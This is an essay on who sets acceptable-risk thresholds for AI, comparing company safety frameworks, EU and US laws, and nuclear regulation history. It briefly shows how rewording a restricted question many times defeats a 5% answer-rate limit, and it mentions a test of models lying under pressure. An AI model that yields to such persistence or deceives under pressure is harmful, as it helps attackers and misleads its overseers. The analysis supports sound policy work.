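*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words that nobody could measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI or did at the time, and they based the criteria on Campos and colleagues' method, so the scores partly reflect how few companies have adopted that method. Readers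 can still check the wording of the policies without accepting the scores.

OpenAI's policy has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. As Anterola and colleagues quote it, a model is High for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Neither definition includes a probability of harm. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a risk threshold because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it doesn't specify how much. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds in February 2026, though it still tests for them. A model could therefore reach High under OpenAI's policy without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, and Anthropic would have no cyberattack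 threshold to apply.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a sensible test for any threshold: different evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's levels pass this test in clear cases, but in borderline cases two evaluators could disagree about which targets are "reasonably hardened".

Anthropic also rates risk in words, using terms such as "very low" and "low" in successive system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. One reader may take these to mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and another 1% and 5%. If the rating changes from "very low" to "low", the public learns that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or increased a hundredfold.

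Companies must also decide what to compare a model with. The Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members in June 2025 found two approaches. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, or it can count only the risk its model adds beyond that of existing tools. Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, while Meta asked whether a model enabled any "net new" harm.

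A fixed baseline can be unfair to a careful company, which may have to hold back a model while a competitor sells an equally dangerous one. Measuring each new model against the tools already available allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each model may add at most 5 expected deaths a year, ten successive models that each add 4 would all meet the limit but together add 40. A company could prevent this only by tracking the total, including the risk from other companies' models.

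### Why an answer rate is not a probability of harm

In its August 2025 safety policy, Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

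A limit of 1 in 20 caps how often the model answers a question from a test set. The risk to the public also depends on who asks, how often they try, whether the answer is correct and whether they can act on it. Most people who ask a forbidden question about viruses are probably students or just curious, and couldn't make a virus.

Repeated attempts can make the limit much weaker than it looks. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who rewords a question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. After 60 attempts, the chance is 95%. A model that meets the limit may therefore help nearly everyone who keeps trying, even if it refuses almost every casual user.

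The limit can also be too strict. A weak model that answers every restricted question with nonsense would fail, although its answers wouldn't help an attacker. A much more capable model that gives excellent instructions to 1 questioner in 25 would pass. In Campos and colleagues' terms, xAI set a threshold for the safeguard without a matching capability threshold or a risk tolerance, so a reader can't tell why the limit is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 2,000.

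The answer rate is still easier to check than OpenAI's and Anthropic's verbal levels, because an independent tester with the same questions can measure it in an afternoon and publish the result. A more useful measure for xAI would be the share of skilled, persistent testers who eventually got dangerous help, which is closer to what the virus calculation requires.

### What the law requires

The exact numbers in AI laws mostly determine which models the laws cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and California's main AI safety law applies above $10^{26}$. The Frontier Model Forum describes such thresholds as at best a first filter, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing.

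In the EU, developers of these models can follow a Code of Practice published in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the code is voluntary, but that a company that complies with it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists the four risks that the code requires developers to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

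The code requires the developer to say how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable. According to the text quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the developer must divide the risk into measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer may also add estimates of the risk itself. The code therefore makes capability thresholds compulsory for signatories and risk thresholds optional, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended for everyday decisions. But it omits their first step, defining a risk threshold as the basis for the rest.

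The code also requires developers to include a safety margin for improvements to the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and users who get round the safeguards. This is better than relying on a test score alone. However, the margin only has to be "appropriate", so two companies could choose very different margins for the same model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy for dealing with any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures for deaths and damage. Neither law sets a limit on how probable such a disaster may be.

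| | Limit on probability | Severity | Who chooses the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | None | Four kinds of risk, with no number of deaths | The developer, who must justify it |
| California, SB 53 | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | Same as California | The developer |

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to know how likely a harm is as well as how severe it would be. In the virus example, a successful attack would kill 50,000 people, far more than 50. With safeguards that let through 1% of attackers, Model A would raise the yearly chance of such an attack by about 1 in 10,000. Lawyers could disagree about whether that risk is material, because the attack would kill so many people but is so unlikely.

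The penalties may discourage companies from setting their own numerical risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anterola and colleagues note that the law has no penalty for missing a standard shared by all companies. If a company promised to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, prosecutors could use that number against it. It would be much easier to fine than a company that promised to keep the risk "acceptable", even if the second company's model was more dangerous.

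## Who should set the threshold

Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but someone with authority has to decide how often is acceptable. In 1980 a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted trial safety goals, proposing both limits on risk and ways to calculate it. The commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history of what followed, calls setting such limits a "predominantly social and political task", though the committee that proposed them consisted of technical experts.

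Bernoulli gave this kind of decision to magistrates without explaining why they should make it. Today the candidates include developers, standards bodies, regulators, legislatures, courts, insurers, international bodies and the people exposed to the risk.

### Knowledge, interests, accountability and consent

Whoever sets a threshold needs enough knowledge to judge whether a strict limit can be met. They should not profit from a loose limit, and someone should be able to overrule or replace them if they decide badly. They also need some form of consent from the people exposed to the risk.

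Consent is the hardest of these to obtain. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it and mostly benefits people further away. One neighbour could block any dam if all of them had to agree, but without any need for their consent, the people further away could impose almost any danger on them. HSE concluded that society has to settle such questions through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes, as it does other large transfers of costs and benefits.

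Developers know their own systems best, but they also gain the most from a loose threshold. This incentive can affect even an honest developer's judgment. If a model narrowly misses the company's threshold a week before launch, managers will look much harder for mistakes in the test than they would if it had narrowly passed.

Standards bodies have technical knowledge without being tied to one product. However, many of the experts who write their standards work for companies that must follow them, and voters can't remove these experts. The IEC avoids the problem by leaving others to choose which of its four safety integrity levels a safety function needs.

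A legislature is accountable and has the best claim to speak for the people exposed, but few of its members can judge whether a limit is achievable. The US Congress dealt with this in 1954 by requiring "adequate protection" from nuclear power and letting the Atomic Energy Commission work out what that meant. The commission and its successor, the NRC, took 32 years to adopt numerical goals. Like the 1954 act, California's SB 53 sets no limit on probability.

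Courts are independent of the developer, but they usually consider accidents one at a time, after they have happened. They can decide whether a company behaved reasonably, as the British court did in *Edwards*, but they can't tell from a single accident whether a fleet of machines fails once in a million hours or once in ten million.

Regulators are a compromise, since they employ specialists and elected politicians can change their powers. But they depend on the industry for information, and their staff sometimes depend on it for their next job. Britain tried to limit the industry's influence by dividing the work. A nine-member commission representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public oversaw the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but could not tell it whether to license a particular reactor. A minister could direct HSE in a specific matter, so elected politicians kept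 some control.

### The Sizewell B inquiry

The British limits on tolerable risk grew out of a dispute over a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, led a public inquiry into the proposal. The inquiry ran from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*.

Layfield's report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. He thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that people had too little information to understand how officials judged nuclear safety. Publishing the guidelines would be a first step, and the public, experts and Parliament could then respond.

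HSE recalls that this attitude was new. Many experts had thought the numbers were too uncertain, and too difficult for most people to understand. Others said openly that public discussion only provoked objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

HSE published its document on 4 February 1988, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard 1988). By late July, only 24 organisations and individuals had commented, according to a written answer in Parliament (Hansard 1988). The commission that oversaw HSE had by then accepted its nuclear advisers' view that the proposed levels of risk were tolerable, provided strict regulation continued. The commission published the comments in November.

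The order of events weakens the claim that the public had a say. The government had already approved Sizewell B when HSE published its limits, and the commission responded months before anyone could read all the comments. Two dozen submissions from a country of 57 million people are also poor evidence of consent.

A second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, had more effect. Michael Barnes, another lawyer, examined HSE's document during the inquiry and thought the yearly risk to any member of the public should be no more than 1 in 100,000, a tenth of HSE's limit. In 1992 HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, because they could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

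HSE rejected Barnes's other proposal, an average risk of at most 1 in 5,000 a year for a plant's workers. The average depended on which workers the operator counted, so an operator could meet the limit by including office staff who were hardly exposed, without making anyone safer.

An inquiry has an advantage over written comments because witnesses have to answer questions in public. Officials can summarise a written comment and then disregard it, but they will find it harder to ignore an inquiry report that recommends a different threshold and explains why.

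### The American consultation

In the United States, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain its safety objectives more clearly. The advisory committee proposed trial goals in October 1980. Most of them consisted of an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower number for it to aim at.

For cancer deaths, the committee used coal as a comparison. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired power station killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is slightly more than a large reactor can produce in a year. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper limit of 10 deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The upper limit therefore allowed a reactor to be as deadly as the cleanest coal plant in the estimate.

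Some industry proposals were surprisingly strict. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested at most 0.1 deaths a year for every 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, less than a tenth of the committee's goal for cancer deaths. But the Forum proposed valuing safety improvements at only $100 per person-rem of radiation prevented (a person-rem is a unit of total dose to everyone exposed), compared with $1,000 in the NRC's 1982 draft.

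This suggests that an industry's interests may affect the rules around a threshold more than they affect the threshold itself. An owner loses nothing by accepting a strict limit that its plant already meets on paper, but a rule that puts a high value on each safety improvement can still cost the owner money by requiring it to keep adding equipment.

The NRC held two workshops in 1981, in California and West Virginia, where people from industry, universities and public-interest groups discussed the options. It published a draft in February 1982, received comments, and issued a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial. In the revision, the NRC dropped the statement that the risk to society should be "as low as reasonably achievable". It also applied the cost test mainly to plants that missed one of the numerical objectives, whereas in the draft it had used the test to look for improvements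 beyond those objectives. Both changes made it easier for the owner of a plant that met the objectives to continue without making further improvements.

The central figure of 0.1% of other risks did not change between the draft and the final policy of 1986. Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public also did not change after consultation. Nobody can prove that 0.1% is right and 0.2% is wrong, which may be why the number in the first draft tends to stay. The officials who write that draft therefore have a lot of influence, even if they listen carefully afterwards.

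A regulator could reduce this influence by publishing several options along with their consequences. General Atomic, a reactor company, did something similar in 1981 when it described two possible policies for accidents with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. One allowed up to 100 later deaths from cancer, and the other only 0.1. People who can't judge a reactor's cooling system can still have a reasonable opinion about which policy to adopt, especially if the regulator also estimates how each would affect the price of electricity.

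### The Oxford survey

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts the same question about AI. Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD ran the survey jointly. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI advisers, and 166 took part. Of those who stated their sector, between a fifth and about a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society. Nearly a third of those who gave a country lived in the United States.

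Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 of them answered the question of who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |

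Participants clearly opposed letting companies set thresholds. This is unsurprising, since they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) and that companies may understate risks to stay below them (+1.44). They opposed governments acting alone much less strongly.

The support for panels is harder to interpret. Nearly everyone can like the idea of a panel because it doesn't specify how the panel would decide. If the companies on it wanted a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the affected people wanted 1 in a million, someone would have to choose between them. The list also didn't include a regulator that consults all these groups and then decides, which is roughly how the NRC set its goals. Some people who chose panels might have preferred that. Members of an official network of advisers may also favour panels of advisers more than other people do.

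People from business differed from the others on some points. They were less supportive of requiring companies to tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (+0.50 against +1.33), and were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, an idea the others supported. The sample is small, but the differences are in the direction one would expect if interests affect opinions.

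Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have suggested that they were. It is useful evidence of what a group of well-informed people preferred in 2024, but it can't make a panel legitimate.

### The risk the public would accept

If consent matters, it would help to know how much risk from AI the public would accept. The Oxford project included a public consultation, but only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Participants discussed what kinds of threshold to use rather than how many deaths would be tolerable. The consultation can't replace a survey of a representative sample.

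The experts only mildly favored asking the public, rating its input at +0.66, the lowest of the six groups in the survey, compared with +1.43 for academic and research institutions. Some warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. The experts were evenly divided on whether to infer acceptable risks from everyday activities such as driving, as Starr did for other technologies.

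That is a good reason not to ask people how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but a weaker reason not to ask what risk they would tolerate. A survey must therefore explain its numbers. HSE told readers that a pound of sugar has about a million grains, so a 1 in a million chance is the chance of picking one particular grain. A survey could also ask half the sample about 1 in 10,000 and the other half about 1 in a million. If both halves gave the same answers, a regulator would know that people were reacting to the subject and ignoring the probability.

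The result would still not settle the threshold. People might accept a higher risk if they benefited, or only a lower one if they distrusted the company. HSE noted that people may regard two hazards differently even when both carry the same chance of death. A regulator could learn more from a few hundred randomly chosen people who had spent several days hearing evidence, though such a group can miss the views of those with the most to lose.

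### The case for a public decision

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", although they want companies to define their own in the meantime. A regulator, unlike any single developer, can also apply the same limit to every competitor, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one, at least within the same country.

Levy and Perl argue that a developer cannot set the threshold for its own product, because the failure rate people should accept cannot be worked out from the system's behaviour or its training data. The authority would put its choice of $\delta$ and its reasons in the certification record, where affected people could challenge them. In their braking example, however, the regulator and the developer define the operating conditions together. Excluding rain or darkness from the test can weaken a certificate as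 much as raising the permitted failure probability, so the public record needs to show who asked for each exclusion.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The experts in the Oxford survey also wanted separate thresholds for different harms (+1.22), which makes sense because a limit on deaths wouldn't cover a cyberattack that shuts down the banks. But a government that allowed a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten kinds of disaster would be allowing nearly 1 in 1,000 overall, so it would also need a limit on the total.

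The main objection to regulators setting the threshold is that they don't know enough. AI companies employ many of the leading specialists and see the most capable models before anyone else. A regulator without that knowledge may ban a harmless product or approve a dangerous one. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to share their evidence and for paying regulators' specialists well, but a weaker one for letting companies choose the threshold, because a company that knows more about a model's abilities has no special knowledge of how many deaths other people should accept. Companies also can't yet estimate the risks reliably, as most of the experts surveyed agreed.

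Regulators sometimes exclude a risk from a threshold because they don't know how to measure it. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means. If an AI regulator excluded deliberate misuse in the same way, its threshold would leave out much of what people fear from AI.

Another objection is that fixed numbers go out of date. This is true of limits on test scores and training compute, which 14 of the 45 people in the OECD consultation worried about. A limit on the yearly probability of a disaster lasts longer, because better models don't change how bad it is to kill 10,000 people. A legislature or regulator could therefore set the acceptable risk and review it every few years, while technical staff update the tests used to check it every few months.

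Governments also tend to act late. The American nuclear goals came after an accident, and the Dutch flood standards came after a flood. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately said a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Companies therefore have good reason to publish their own thresholds until regulators act, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

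### Liability and insurance

Some economists would prefer to make developers pay for all the harm they cause instead of setting a threshold. A developer would then have a reason to make its system safer whenever doing so cost less than the harm it prevented, and officials would not have to know anything about neural networks.

The argument fails when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model, a disaster would cause $100 billion of damage, and the company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion. Using the break-even formula $B/L$ with its own money, it would release the model at any probability of disaster up to

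$$\frac{2}{5} = 40\%$$

If it had to pay for everything, the limit would be 2/100, or 2%.

Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, because an insurer that might have to pay the full $100 billion would charge accordingly or demand better safeguards. But insurers have limits too. When General Atomic studied reactor accidents in 1981, the most that insurers would cover was about $300 million of damage for an accident with a yearly probability of around 1 in 100,000. The expected loss was only

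$$10^{-5} \times \$300 \text{ million} = \$3{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

so a power company could easily have paid ten times that. The more likely obstacle was the size of a single payout. Congress had already capped reactor owners' liability in 1957, which removed some of the financial pressure that liability is supposed to provide.

Chauncey Starr, then at the power companies' research institute, argued that owners would often demand more safety than the public did, because an accident can destroy an expensive reactor. But a containment building protects the neighbours and does little to save the reactor, so he wanted the regulator to set requirements for containment and for building reactors far from towns. AI companies similarly have a strong financial reason to stop thieves from copying a model, but a weaker one to stop paying customers from using it to harm strangers.

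Insurance should work much better for driverless cars than for technologies that could cause a pandemic or human extinction. Car crashes are frequent, most claims are affordable, and insurers can soon tell which company's cars cause more crashes. Higher premiums can then encourage companies to make their cars safer than any fixed limit requires. For a pandemic or extinction, insurers would have too few past claims to calculate a premium, and after extinction no one would be alive to pay or receive compensation.

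Liability can also depend on a threshold. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could become a benchmark in court, as risk standards have in aviation and medicine. A developer could then defend itself by showing that its system met the threshold. If the regulator had set the threshold too high, accident victims might find it harder to win compensation than if there were none.

### Risks that cross borders

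A national regulator answers only to its own country, but fallout, computer viruses and diseases can cross borders. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population would receive all the profits from a technology that could kill the same proportion of people in every country. If its government counted only its own citizens in $B/L$, it would accept a failure probability 100 times higher than if it counted everyone.

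An international threshold would correct this, and the experts in the Oxford survey wanted thresholds to be consistent across countries (+1.14). But an international body is far from the people affected, and it usually can't force a powerful member to obey. The United States still uses a core-damage limit ten times looser than the one the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers use.

More realistically, governments could agree on the highest risk that any of them may allow, and each could set a stricter limit if it wished. Other countries would need a way to check that a government was meeting the limit, or they would have to trust it even though its own companies were profiting. Participants in the survey rated the statement on external verification higher than any other (+1.56), though they had in mind checks on companies rather than governments.

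### Changing a threshold

A threshold that nobody can change will eventually be wrong. New evidence may show that an accident would be worse than expected, or a new safeguard may make a stricter limit practical. Most of the experts surveyed thought thresholds should be "future-proof" (+1.47). Schuett and colleagues take the term to mean that regulators should update thresholds often, but admit that some people may have read it as meaning that thresholds should not need updating.

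The body that sets a threshold is the natural one to revise it, under the same procedure. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1998), staff asked the commissioners to approve recommended changes to the 1986 policy, partly to make it consistent with current practice. That is sensible if practice has improved, but if plants have become less safe, it lowers the standard to match.

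Competition makes developers and governments more likely to loosen a threshold. Suppose one developer holds back a model because it misses the company's threshold, and a rival releases a similar one. The first developer can then argue that the danger already exists and that its own model would add little. If the rival reasons the same way next time, both thresholds will gradually rise. A company can change its own policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did when it dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds in February 2026. A regulator faces less competitive pressure at home, but a government may still loosen a limit because it fears falling behind another country.

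Some rules would make it harder for developers to get thresholds loosened. A regulator could refuse to loosen a threshold for any product it is already assessing, which would stop a developer that had just failed a test from lobbying for a new limit. It could tighten a threshold quickly when it found a danger, but hold a full public inquiry before loosening one. It could also publish the number of deaths expected under each threshold. If 50 plants could each have an accident that killed 1,000 people, raising the permitted probability for each plant from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year would increase the expected deaths from 0.5 to 5 a year.

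A regulator can relax a threshold without giving in to industry. Reviewers accepted a failure probability for the Sizewell B protection system ten times as high as first planned, but only after finding that the whole plant would still be safe enough. Regulators could make this a general rule, allowing a looser limit for one part of a system only if the total risk to the people exposed stays within its original limit.

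Whoever tightens a threshold must also decide how to treat existing products. HSE applied Barnes's stricter figure only to new power stations, while older ones had to meet the old limit and make any further improvements that were reasonably practicable. Since a reactor can run for 40 years or more, this approach leaves less safe reactors in service for a long time. AI developers replace their models much faster, so a stricter limit for new models would soon cover most of those in use, although nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.
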